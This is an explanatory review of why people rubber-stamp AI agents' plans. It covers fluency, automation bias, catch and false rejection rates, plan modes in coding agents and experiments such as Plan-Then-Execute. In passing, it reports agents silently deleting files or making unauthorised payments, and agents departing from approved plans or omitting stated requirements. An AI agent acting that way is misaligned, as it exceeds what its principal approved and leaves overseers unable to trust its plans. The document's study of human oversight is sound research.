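# Fluency and rubber-stamping when people review plans written by AI agents

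## What a person is asked to check when an AI agent presents its plan

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task over many steps and chooses which tools to use. Unlike a chatbot, which only answers questions, an agent may read files, run commands, send messages or spend money before anyone looks at the result. Some of these actions are hard to undo. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) mentions agents that silently delete files or make payments nobody authorised. Many agents therefore pause and ask a person for approval before they act. That person is usually the *principal*, the one whose instruction the agent is carrying out.

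The pause should catch, among other problems, *misread intent*, a gap between what the principal wanted and what the agent took the instruction to mean. Instructions are short and leave things out, so the agent guesses the rest. The principal may then see a clear and well-organised description of the wrong job, even if the agent is working properly and not trying to deceive anyone. Researchers in several fields have worked on parts of the question of how often people notice this and why they sometimes miss it.

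### Restatements, plans and permission prompts

An agent can show the principal three things. A *restatement* describes, in the agent's own words, what the principal has asked it to do. A *plan* lists the steps the agent proposes to take, and the principal sees it before the agent takes them. A *permission prompt* is a request to approve a single action, such as running a command.

A feature request used in *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026), a study of how developers review plans, illustrates the difference. The request was for recoverable deletion in Karakeep, an open-source bookmark manager. Deleted bookmarks should disappear from views and search, but users should be able to restore them or delete them permanently. Automatic cleanup was optional. Suppose an agent restates this as "deleted bookmarks will go to a trash folder, where users can restore them". Its plan might then have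 a dozen steps, including a new database column, a filter on search results and, near the end, a nightly job that empties the trash after thirty days. The permission prompts would come later, one command at a time.

Suppose the principal wanted deleted bookmarks to stay recoverable forever. The agent's restatement of the request fits both that wish and its opposite, and the prompt for the command that alters the database looks fine too. Only one line of the plan shows that the agent misread the request.

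Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a "plan mode" for this kind of review. According to the manual page *Choose a permission mode*, the agent in this mode reads files, runs commands to explore the project and writes a plan. In ordinary sessions, the software blocks edits until the user approves the plan. The user can approve it and let the agent proceed in "auto mode", where a second model reviews actions in the user's place. The user can also approve the plan but review each edit individually, or keep planning and tell the agent what to change. A keyboard shortcut opens the plan in a text editor, where the user can change it directly.

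How much a person reads after that depends on which of these they pick. In Manual mode, permission prompts precede most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. A principal who approves a plan into auto mode may see few further requests, so the plan can easily be the last thing they read before the work is finished. The second model is a poor substitute for the principal in judging whether the work matches what they intended. It does check for actions that go beyond the request, but *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes its main targets as actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. An unwanted cleanup job added to the user's own code is none of these when the agent writes it.

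Other coding agents, including Codex and Cursor, also have plan modes, and the feature has spread beyond programming. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, built one for Microsoft Excel that limits a plan to seven one-sentence steps and leaves out low-level technical detail. In their example, a user asks for a household budget. The agent first asks about the time period and sources of income, then shows a plan whose expenses section includes debt payments. The user deletes that category, which they don't need, and asks for a chart.

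The agent's opening questions in that example are clarifying questions, which the principal answers by supplying information. Google's *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* describes a tool that lets Google's coding agent stop its research and ask the user targeted questions where it would otherwise guess. In a restatement or a plan, however, the agent has already made its guesses, and the principal has to find them.

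Armies separate restating an order from presenting a plan to carry it out. A subordinate leader first gives a *confirmation brief*, restating the order to the commander very soon after receiving it. Chief Executive's *I Don't Know What I've Said Until You Tell Me* says this takes a few minutes per person. The subordinate returns later to give a *back-brief*, which presents a plan for carrying out the order. Usage varies between services, and Marine Corps University's *Brief Purpose* says the confirmation brief also covers how subordinates intend to accomplish the mission.

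### The reviewer's two tasks

Approving a plan involves two jobs that require different knowledge. One is to compare the plan with what the principal wants. The principal is the authority on this, however technically skilled the agent is. A user reviewing a budget plan can see that a debt category doesn't belong without knowing anything about spreadsheets.

The comparison is still harder than it sounds, because a reviewer can see an unwanted item on the page but will notice a missing one only by keeping the original wish in mind while reading. Sometimes the reviewer doesn't yet know what they want. Kumar and colleagues point to earlier research in which people who program for their own purposes tended to discover their requirements as they went along. Such a person may first think about a question when reading a plan that already answers it, which gives that answer an advantage.

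The other job is to foresee what the plan will do. The principal may have less information than the agent, which has just read the whole project. Unlike a commander hearing a back-brief, who has usually done the subordinate's job at some point, someone who asks an agent for software may never have written any. Mitchell and colleagues include this foresight among the duties of an agent's user, who has to anticipate the consequences of each step while trying to get their own work done.

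In interviews with ten software practitioners, Felder and colleagues found that people often checked whether the agent had understood the request but not whether its proposal would work, which was especially hard to judge in unfamiliar code. One interviewee described a plan that relied on a connection the company's network did not allow. The agent had overlooked the rule, which was buried in another team's wiki. Another interviewee said that some constraints existed only "in someone's head". With only ten interviewees, recruited through the researchers' own contacts, the study can't establish how common this is, but it makes sense that people check what they are able to judge.

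The two jobs also overlap, because a reviewer has to work out what a plan's steps will do before comparing the plan with what they want. "Empty the trash after thirty days" is easy to understand, but the plan might express the same decision as a scheduled task with a retention setting. A reviewer who doesn't know what a retention setting does can read that line carefully, find nothing that conflicts with their wishes, and approve it, even when the line shows that the agent misunderstood the request. A short restatement avoids this problem but leaves out the details where misunderstandings tend to be.

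Even a perfect review of a plan doesn't check whether the agent will follow it. One of the interviewees had watched an agent explain the requirements correctly and then omit them from the code. Felder and colleagues also cite an analysis of 16,991 runs of programming agents in which the agents often departed from the plans in their instructions. Experienced developers nonetheless tend to treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do, according to research that Mitchell and colleagues review. An error introduced after approval is still a failure, but it shouldn't count against the person who approved the plan.

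### Catch rate and false rejection rate

Measuring how well people review requires two numbers. The *catch rate* is the share of faulty plans, restatements or actions that the reviewer rejects or corrects. The *false rejection rate* is the share of sound ones that the reviewer rejects. Both come from signal detection theory, a statistical way of describing how well an observer tells a signal from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied the theory to people looking for inaccurate and unfair outputs, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring AI systems in general as this kind of detection task.

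The easiest figure for companies to collect is the approval rate, the share of all requests that users accept, but it can't show on its own how well users review plans. Suppose two reviewers are each given the same 1,000 plans, of which 50 rest on a misreading and 950 are sound.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Misread plans rejected (of 50) | 45 | 5 |
| Sound plans rejected (of 950) | 10 | 50 |
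| Plans approved (of 1,000) | 945 | 945 |
| Approval rate | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| Catch rate | 90% | 10% |
| False rejection rate | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| Misread plans that go ahead | 5 | 45 |

Reviewers A and B have the same approval rate, but A stops nearly every plan that should be stopped, while B lets through nine times as many misread plans and rejects more good ones. Someone who rejected 55 plans at random, without reading any, would have the same approval rate and catch on average two or three of the 50 misread plans, so B's reading has helped very little.

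The algebra is short. If *m* is the share of plans that are misread, *C* the catch rate and *F* the false rejection rate, then

approval rate = 1 − [*m* × *C* + (1 − *m*) × *F*].

That is one equation with three unknowns. Even someone who knew that *m* was 5% could infer nothing about *C* from an approval rate of 94.5%, because the 55 rejections could include all 50 misread plans or none of them. The approval rate limits *C* only when there are fewer rejections than misread plans. A reviewer who rejected 10 of these 1,000 plans could have caught at most 10 of the 50, a catch rate of 20%. But calculating that limit requires the number of misread plans, which nobody knows in ordinary use.

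The same caution applies to Anthropic's published figures for Claude Code, whose users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. Users seem to engage more with plans, but the rejection rate doesn't measure whether they reject the right ones. A user may send a plan back because they have changed their mind or thought of an extra feature. And a user who corrects a misread line in the text editor and then presses "yes" has caught an error that won't show up in a count of approvals.

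The catch rate is also not enough by itself, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on how to test people's work with AI, makes this point about checking in general. A test that scores only the errors found "rewards suspicion", so the paper recommends placing true but surprising statements among the false ones. It combines the two rates in the standard measure of sensitivity, *d′* = *z*(*C*) − *z*(*F*), where *z* converts a proportion into the matching point on a normal curve. A score of zero means the reviewer cannot tell faulty from sound at all. Reviewer A scores about 3.6 and reviewer B about 0.3.

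A second measure from the same theory, the criterion, is how much evidence of a fault a reviewer needs before rejecting a plan. Attempts to improve review, such as a warning label or a stern instruction, may only make people more suspicious. They then reject more faulty plans but also more sound ones, so the catch rate rises even though they are no better at telling the two apart. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examines this kind of shift in language models acting as reviewers, which can become more likely to reject correct work when they are given longer records of how an answer was produced.

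Measuring either rate requires knowing which plans are faulty. Researchers usually plant the errors themselves, often only one or two per person so that participants don't catch on. A participant who sees a single faulty plan has a catch rate of either 0 or 100%, which is a poor measure of that person's performance, so researchers need to look at the rate for the whole group.

A reviewer with a low catch rate may still be acting reasonably, because how readily someone should reject plans depends on how rare errors are and how serious each kind of mistake is. Five of the ten practitioners who spoke to Felder and colleagues had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could reverse the work or expected to inspect the result. This can be a sensible risk for a small change to a test project, but the risk grows as the work gets harder to undo. It is still *rubber-stamping*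 if the reviewer approves the plan without any check that could have led to a rejection.

### Four suspected causes

Researchers suspect four main reasons why people approve plans they would have rejected if they had looked more closely. The first is *fluency*, how easy a text is to read and understand, which people may take as a sign that it is true. The second is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to miss problems it doesn't flag, despite contrary evidence. The third is *approval fatigue*, the decline in attention as a person answers many similar requests. The fourth is that reviewers may lack the expertise to judge a plan they could not have written.

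No single kind of study covers all of this. Laboratory experiments on fluent text and on machine advice isolate the first two causes, but most don't involve agents. Experiments in which users approve or edit an agent's plan are closer to the real situation, as are studies of whether people notice when something they just said is restated wrongly. Studies of specialists judging AI proposals address missing expertise, and experiments on repeated warnings and permission requests address fatigue. Usage records from deployed coding agents cover far more decisions than any experiment, but they rarely show which approvals were mistakes. Trials of changes to the review process test whether any of the four causes can be remedied.

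## Laboratory experiments on fluent text and on following machine advice

Long before AI agents existed, psychologists were studying why fluent text convinces people and why people follow advice from machines. In a typical experiment, a participant reads a statement or receives a prompt from a computer and decides whether to believe it. The experimenter already knows the right answer and can therefore change one feature, such as the colour of the type or the length of an explanation, and measure the effect on people's judgement.

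### Ease of reading and judged truth

People notice how hard a text is to read, and research on fluency suggests that they treat this feeling as information. Clear print, familiar content and plain wording make reading feel easy, but readers don't know exactly what caused the ease. They tend to take it as a sign of truth when judging whether a statement is true, and may also take it as a sign that they have understood the statement if that is what they are wondering about.

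Schwarz (2020) distinguishes how easy a text is to perceive from how easy it is to understand. A plan written as a short numbered list in good English is easy in both ways, whatever it proposes.

People have some reason to trust text that is easy to take in. They usually hear a true statement more often than any particular false version of it, so familiar claims are more likely to be true. And when a colleague explains a job in a muddle, they have often misunderstood it. But smooth wording from a language model isn't evidence that it has the right job, because it can describe the wrong one just as smoothly.

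Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, isolated ease of reading by varying the colour of the type. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Half named well-known cities and half obscure ones, and some of the statements were false. Some appeared in blue or red, which are easy to read against white, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to read. People judged the statements that were harder to read true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones significantly more often. The colour of the type has no bearing on where a city is, so the extra "true" answers can't have come from better judgement. People seem to have needed less evidence to accept a statement that was easy to read.

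The effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations. In a 2010 meta-analysis, Dechêne and colleagues estimated a larger effect, about 0.49, for having seen a statement before. That difference may matter for restatements, which reuse much of the principal's wording. If the principal asked for "recoverable deletion" and the agent's restatement contains the same phrase, the sentence will feel familiar even if the agent means something else by it. None of these experiments tested this directly.

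### The illusion of explanatory depth

People are also poor judges of how well they understand things. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) demonstrated this with everyday objects, and *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood how 48 items work, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of these, they wrote a causal explanation that connected every step to the next. They then answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again.

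People rated their understanding higher before they wrote explanations than afterwards. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimate the *illusion of explanatory depth*. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as national capitals, for the plots of films, or for procedures such as cooking pasta. Later researchers found it in experts as well as novices.

One possible reason is that people answer an easier question than the one they were asked. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker who asks "How does this work?" They want to know which button to press, not how short-range radio works. Someone who can operate a device may report that they understand it when they understand only what it does.

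An agent's plan mixes the kinds of knowledge that Rozenblit and Keil compared. It is written as a procedure, and people judge their grasp of procedures fairly well. But its effects depend on mechanisms, such as how a database treats deleted records, and people overrate their understanding of mechanisms more. A reviewer may be right that they followed every step of a plan and still have little idea what will happen when the agent carries it out. This extrapolates to software from an experiment on people's understanding of objects such as zippers, which did not test whether well-written text makes the illusion of understanding worse. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that easy access to answers from AI will increase such illusions, but this is a prediction.

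### Does harder reading make people more careful?

If easy text makes people accept too much, harder text might make them think. Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues reported in 2007 that it did. They gave 40 Princeton students the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short mathematics problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Students who read the problems in a faint, awkward font solved an average of 2.45, compared with 1.90 for students who read them in normal type. The idea spread through academic papers and several bestselling books.

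The finding did not replicate. Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don’t Help People Solve Math Problems*, pooled the original experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, covering more than 7,300 participants. Participants solved an average of 1.43 problems in normal type and 1.42 in hard-to-read type. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of hard-to-read type ran from 0.06 fewer correct answers to 0.05 more, which rules out an effect of any practical size. Only the original experiment had found a significant benefit.

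That benefit came entirely from one of the three problems, which 4 of the 20 students with normal type had solved. In another sample of 300 Princeton students, half solved it. Meyer and colleagues calculate that if the original 20 had done as well, the result would not have been statistically significant. They also checked whether hard type helps only people with high ability, as defenders of the finding had proposed, and found no sign of it. People took slightly longer with hard type, about 53 seconds instead of 50, but did not give more correct answers. *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems* (Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich, 2020) later reached the same conclusion with a wider range of problems.

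The same paper includes a smaller replication failure, on a task closer to reviewing plans. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although the man in the story was Noah. The question is well formed but has one wrong detail where nobody is looking for it, much like a misreading in an otherwise sensible plan. Song and Schwarz reported in 2008 that a hard-to-read font helped people notice the substitution. Meyer and Frederick tried to repeat this and found no such effect.

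These failures don't undermine the link between how easy a statement is to read and whether people judge it true, because Reber and Schwarz measured belief and the font experiments measured reasoning. But they remove the grounds for assuming that fluent text stops careful thought and that awkward text restores it. There is little reason to expect that making a plan harder to read would improve its review.

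### Explanations written by language models

Text from a language model usually comes with reasons, unlike a bare statement such as "Osorno is in Chile". In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how these reasons affect people's confidence. Their 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The questions came from multiple-choice tests in academic subjects and from trivia. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, all now old models, and between 50% and 63% were correct.

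People could barely tell right answers from wrong ones when they read the models' ordinary explanations. Steyvers and colleagues measured this with the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Participants scored about 0.59 to 0.60. Under the usual assumptions, that corresponds to a sensitivity, *d′*, of between 0.3 and 0.4, about as poor as that of the imaginary reviewer who caught 5 misread plans in 50. The models' internal probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained information about likely errors that was missing from the explanations.

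In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanation and how sure it sounded. For example, the answer to a question about two colliding carts could be a bare "I am sure that the answer is [A]", or it could include a one-sentence reason or a full paragraph. GPT-3.5's long explanations were typically 115 words and its short ones 34. People were most confident in answers with long explanations and least confident in answers with no reason. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the explanations were long. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons.

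People did respond to wording, becoming less confident when a response said "I am not sure" and more confident when it said "I am sure." When Steyvers and colleagues selected the responses whose wording matched the model's internal probability, people's ratings tracked the truth more closely. This method works only if the internal probability reflects the model's uncertainty, so it would not flag an instruction that an agent has confidently misread.

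Seeing a model's answer can make people more confident even when they have already given their own, although answering first is often suggested as a way to reduce overreliance. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), an experiment with a main sample of 1,161 people, participants answered each question and rated their confidence before some of them saw a model's answer. Confidence then rose, most of all in the group that also saw how confident the model was.

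Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, separated the effect of an explanation from that of the answer itself. They gave 308 people eight yes-or-no questions, chosen because fewer than half of a pilot group had answered them correctly. Each came with a response from a fictional model called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong, half had an explanation and half had links to sources, in every combination. Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources increased agreement with right answers, though less than explanations did, and reduced agreement with wrong ones. People were also less likely to accept a wrong answer if its explanation contradicted itself.

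An earlier round of sessions with 16 people suggests why sources help. One participant asked ChatGPT how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT used the wrong board size, and the participant accepted its answer until a source gave the right size. The calculation looked fine because the error was in its premise. A plan that misreads the principal's intent has the same kind of error, but the principal can't check their intent against a linked source.

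### Reasoning traces, summaries and arguments on both sides

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared the kinds of explanation that users now commonly see. Some models produce a *reasoning trace*, which is the text they write while working towards an answer, but many products show a summary of it instead. A model can also write an explanation to justify an answer it already has. Palod and colleagues added an explanation that argues both for and against the answer.

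The participants were high-school graduates, chosen with the aim of finding people who could follow an explanation but couldn't easily solve the problem themselves. Each judged answers to eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a hard Indian entrance examination for engineering colleges. Four of the answers were wrong. Each of the five conditions had 25 people, who earned 25 cents for every answer they judged correctly.

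Their results convert directly into a catch rate for wrong answers and a false rejection rate for right ones. The last column gives the *d′* calculated from these two rates.

| What people saw with the answer | Catch rate | False rejection rate | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.8% | 39.6% | 0.2 |
| Explanation for the answer | 42.0% | 26.0% | 0.4 |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 49.0% | 34.0% | 0.4 |
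| Full reasoning trace | 46.0% | 25.0% | 0.6 |
| Arguments for and against | 53.1% | 32.3% | 0.5 |

Palod and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion about reasoning traces. They conclude that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right, and that only two-sided explanations improve judgement. But people who saw a trace accepted 54.0% of wrong answers, about the same as people who saw no explanation (54.2%), and accepted far more of the right ones. Their overall accuracy was 60.4%, the same as for people who saw two-sided explanations. People who saw two-sided explanations rejected the largest share of wrong answers, but their seven-point lead over people who saw no explanation could easily be chance, because each condition had only about 100 judgements of wrong answers.

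Only the one-sided explanation had a lower catch rate than no explanation, and that difference is even smaller, though it is in the same direction as the result of the larger experiment by Kim and colleagues, who had also asked a model to argue for wrong answers. A text written to justify an answer may hide the answer's weaknesses better than a trace, which can include false starts and reversals. A finished plan is probably closer to such a text than to a trace, since the agent writes it to present what it has settled on.

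Participants rated the one-sided explanation helpful 83% of the time and the full trace only 56.5%. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and were right in 56% of their judgements. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted the answer 36% of the time and were right in 67%. Most of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, so a confusing trace was a useful warning, while a clear one was much less useful as reassurance. This fits with people using ease of reading as evidence, but the clear and confusing traces were not randomly assigned, and harder problems may have caused both the confusion and the errors.

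### Errors of omission and commission

These experiments all concern whether text convinces people. Research on automation bias began with a different worry, that using a machine can lead people to stop looking at information they already have. It grew out of aviation, where computers had taken over much of the monitoring that pilots used to do.

The bias produces two kinds of error. In an *error of omission*, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. In an *error of commission*, a person follows a machine's instruction without checking it, or despite evidence that it is wrong. A principal reviewing the plan in the bookmark example can make either error. If the agent asks only about the name of the new database column, the principal may consider the name and overlook the nightly cleanup job, which is an error of omission. If the agent recommends the job and the principal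 agrees despite having wanted to keep everything, the principal makes an error of commission.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the classic experiment on following machine advice in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes it in detail. Eighty students worked on a simplified flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or when their aircraft passed a point on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

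Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18 of them, or 3%. Both groups had the events on the same screen, so the aid must have caused the difference. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, so they caught only 35%. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and just one person followed none.

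They did this even though they knew the aid was fallible. On average they estimated that it announced 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%, and they underestimated the accuracy of its instructions by a similar amount. So people can keep following a machine that they say is unreliable. The participants who made the most errors tended to agree that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map.

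Students still did better with the aid, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 without it. So although relying on a good machine can lead to automation bias, someone who stops relying on it may make more mistakes overall. Students with the aid performed about as well as the aid itself, which handled 88 events properly, even though they had instruments that would have let them correct it.

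Skitka's second experiment, with 144 students, tested several remedies. Three of them reduced neither kind of error: adding a second crew member, adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions, and telling students during training that they must check. Students who learned specifically about the two kinds of error followed fewer wrong instructions, 2.59 of six compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. But they missed just as many unannounced events, so it seems easier to make people suspicious of what a machine tells them than to make them look for what it has left out.

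### The attention account

Parasuraman and Manzey argued in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review of the field, that attention plays a central part in these errors. When several tasks compete, people move attention away from the one that a machine seems to be handling. This is usually a sensible use of limited attention, and it causes errors only when the machine is wrong. Some people then never look at the information that would reveal the machine's error, while others look at it but pay too little attention to notice the contradiction.

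This helps explain why warnings had so little effect in Skitka's experiments. A person can intend to check while operating the joystick takes up the attention that checking requires. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that the problem affects experts as well as novices, and that practice and instructions don't reliably prevent it. For someone reviewing an agent's plan, the competing task is often the rest of their job, since people delegate work so they can do something else.

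Seeing an AI tool make errors can reduce people's reliance on it. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults a tool's attempts at ten diagrams, of which one, three or five were wrong, depending on the group. Participants could then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. Bids averaged 27 cents among people who had seen one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. The differences were in the right direction but small. If the tool had kept succeeding at the rate each group had seen, the chance to use it would have been worth 45 cents to the first group and 25 to the last.

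Participants in that experiment also saw a summary of how many attempts had failed, so they could not miss the errors. Someone who approves a plan they misread may not discover the mistake for weeks, or ever. Each unnoticed error looks like a success and gives them another reason to check less carefully.

### Doctors with faulty advice

Most of these participants were students or online workers answering questions outside their field. Professionals might do better with material they know. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers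 had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

Doctors with sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy, and those with the partly faulty set scored 73.3%. Since only half of the cases contained errors, the drop on those cases was probably about twice the average drop. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether imperfect advice is worse than none. The doctors had medical knowledge and training in AI and were free to ignore the recommendations, but the faulty ones still lowered their accuracy.

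### Checking facts and checking wishes

Nearly all of these experiments ask people to judge something that has a known answer, such as whether a city is in Chile or a gauge is in the red zone. A principal instead has to compare a text with what they want. Some of the differences between these tasks could strengthen the effects found in the experiments, and others could weaken them.

Kim and colleagues and Palod and colleagues deliberately chose questions that their participants would struggle to answer, so some of the poor performance reflects ignorance. In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw only the model's answer judged it correctly 80% of the time when they said they already knew the solution, and 47% of the time when they said they couldn't solve the problem. These groups are small, but the gap is much larger than any difference between types of explanation. A principal reading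 a restatement of their own request should be closer to the people who knew the solution.

People don't always use the right information when they have it, though. Skitka's students had perfectly accurate gauges and still followed most of the wrong instructions. Checking a plan against what you want is harder than checking a gauge, because what you want isn't on the screen. The cues that helped people in Kim's experiment may also be missing, since a plan built on a misreading of what someone wants can be consistent throughout, and no outside source will contradict it.

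The rates don't transfer either. Half of the answers were wrong in the experiments by Kim and by Palod, and the aid in the flight simulator failed on 12% of events. A user whose agent misreads one instruction in fifty has far less reason to be on guard. But a user who cares about the result may read more carefully than a student earning course credit.

Reviews are also hard to score because there is no answer key for a principal's wishes. Researchers can instead give participants a written goal and plant a step that conflicts with it. Participants then compare one text with another, and the goal can't shift or fade as a wish of their own might.

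## Experiments in which users approved or edited an AI agent's plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gave 248 people a written goal and an agent's plan for reaching it, and asked whether they trusted the plan. The participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, now several generations old, and worked in a simulation, so no real money changed hands. Each participant oversaw six everyday tasks: exchanging currency, paying off a credit card, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The researchers chose the tasks so that three of the agent's plans were sound and three had flaws.

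About half of the participants could rewrite, add, delete or split steps in each plan before the agent started. The others had to use the plan as it was. In each half, some people then approved or corrected the agent's actions one at a time, while the rest let it run by itself. Each of the four resulting groups had 60 to 64 people.

All participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. The researchers rated every plan from 1 to 5, including the edited ones, and counted only a 5 as good. An answer scored 1 for *calibrated trust* if the person trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted a plan rated lower, and 0 otherwise. If distrust counts as a rejection, the average score depends on the catch rate *C*, the false rejection rate *F* and the share *m* of plans that have flaws:

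calibrated trust = *m* × *C* + (1 − *m*) × (1 − *F*).

The participants' average score was 0.50, which is what someone would get by trusting every plan or none when half of the plans are flawed.

### Two transactions in one step

The currency task illustrates the difficulty participants faced. It called for two transactions, first buying 10,000 euros with dollars and then selling 5,000 dollars for euros. The agent's plan had two main steps, to log in and to "conduct foreign exchange transactions", with the purchase and the sale listed in sensible detail under the second.

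The agent turned each main step into exactly one action, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. The tutorial had explained the one-action rule, and participants who could edit the plan could prevent the error by splitting the second step in two, which took one click and a little typing. The plan failed for everyone who couldn't edit it, but 89% of them in one group and 80% in the other trusted it.

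Editing helped a little. The plan's average rating rose from 2.0 to 2.3 in one editing group and 2.4 in the other, and both transactions went through for 10% of participants in the first group and 13% in the second. Nobody without the editing tools got that result, so these percentages are a fair estimate of how many people found and fixed the fault.

The table gives the results for all six tasks. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for people who let the agent run by itself and the second is for people who approved each action.

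| Task | Original plan | Trusted it, among people who couldn't edit | Plan rating before editing | Plan rating after editing | Correct result when fully automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency | Flawed | 89%, 80% | 2.0 | 2.3, 2.4 | 0% |
| Credit card | Flawed | 79%, 89% | 3.0 | 2.9, 2.9 | 78% |
| Television repair | Flawed | 90%, 97% | 3.0 | 2.7, 2.9 | 44% |
| Alarms | Sound | 94%, 97% | 5.0 | 4.3, 4.8 | 95% |
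| Flights | Sound | 87%, 84% | 5.0 | 4.6, 4.8 | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | Sound | 81%, 81% | 5.0 | 4.7, 4.6 | 6% |

Between 79% and 97% of the people who couldn't edit trusted the flawed plans. Averaging the figures in the table gives 87% trust for both the flawed plans and the sound ones. The catch rate and the false rejection rate were therefore both about 13%, so the sensitivity, *d′*, was zero, meaning that these participants as a group did not distinguish sound plans from flawed ones.

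He and colleagues found a strong correlation, 0.72, between a plan's quality and calibrated trust, and took it as a sign that people calibrate their trust well when the plan is good. But the scoring would produce that correlation even if people trusted nearly every plan, because they would be right about the good plans and wrong about the bad ones. The correlation between a plan's quality and whether people trusted it was only 0.06.

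They attribute the misplaced trust to the plans looking plausible, with a clear structure that covered most of what the task required. Some participants' comments fit this explanation. One found planning hard and "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". But every plan in the experiment was tidy, so the experiment can't separate the effect of good presentation from a general habit of approving plans.

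### What editing and step-by-step approval added

Of the 121 participants who could edit the plans, 104 changed at least one. Together they pressed the delete button 394 times, the add button 183 times and the split button 126 times. Average calibrated trust among those who could edit was still 0.50, the same as among those who could only view the plans.

Many of their changes made the plans worse. Ratings fell for all three plans that were good to begin with, and fell most for the alarm plan, whose average dropped from 5.0 to 4.3 in one group. The alarms were then set correctly for 75% and 82% of the people who could edit the plan, compared with 95% and 89% of those who couldn't. The true damage may be slightly larger, because the researchers excluded four participants who produced more than three low-quality plans. It isn't clear why people made good plans worse. One participant complained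 that the plans were "far, far too detailed", and deleting a substep that looks unnecessary would lower a plan's rating if the substep held a time or card number the agent needed.

People who edited plans also reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration on a standard workload questionnaire. Approving individual actions took more effort too. People who edited were less confident in the plans than people who didn't, which might have been useful if the plans they doubted had been the flawed ones.

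Step-by-step approval clearly helped with one task, the trip to Japan. The plan was sound, but when the agent had to choose between itineraries, it usually picked one that conflicted with the instruction. Among people who couldn't edit the plan, the result was correct for 6% of those who let the agent run and 23% of those who approved each action. The difference was about the same among people who could edit the plan. Approving each action let some people catch an error that no review of the plan could have revealed, but more than three quarters of those who did so still got a wrong result.

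In the currency task, approving actions did not help participants who could not edit the plan. They might notice that the sale of dollars was missing, but they had no step left in which to make the sale. Across all six tasks, people who edited the plans and approved the actions got a correct result 56% of the time, compared with 54% for people who did neither.

### What the trust figures measure

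None of the three flaws was a misreading of the user's intent. The currency plan lists both transactions, so someone comparing it with the instruction line by line would find nothing missing. The credit-card plan lacks a step for looking up the full card number, though the user had given only the last five digits. The repair plan ends with an unnecessary step, "notify the user", which matched none of the agent's available actions. In the run that He and colleagues print, the agent responded to that step by submitting the repair request a second time.

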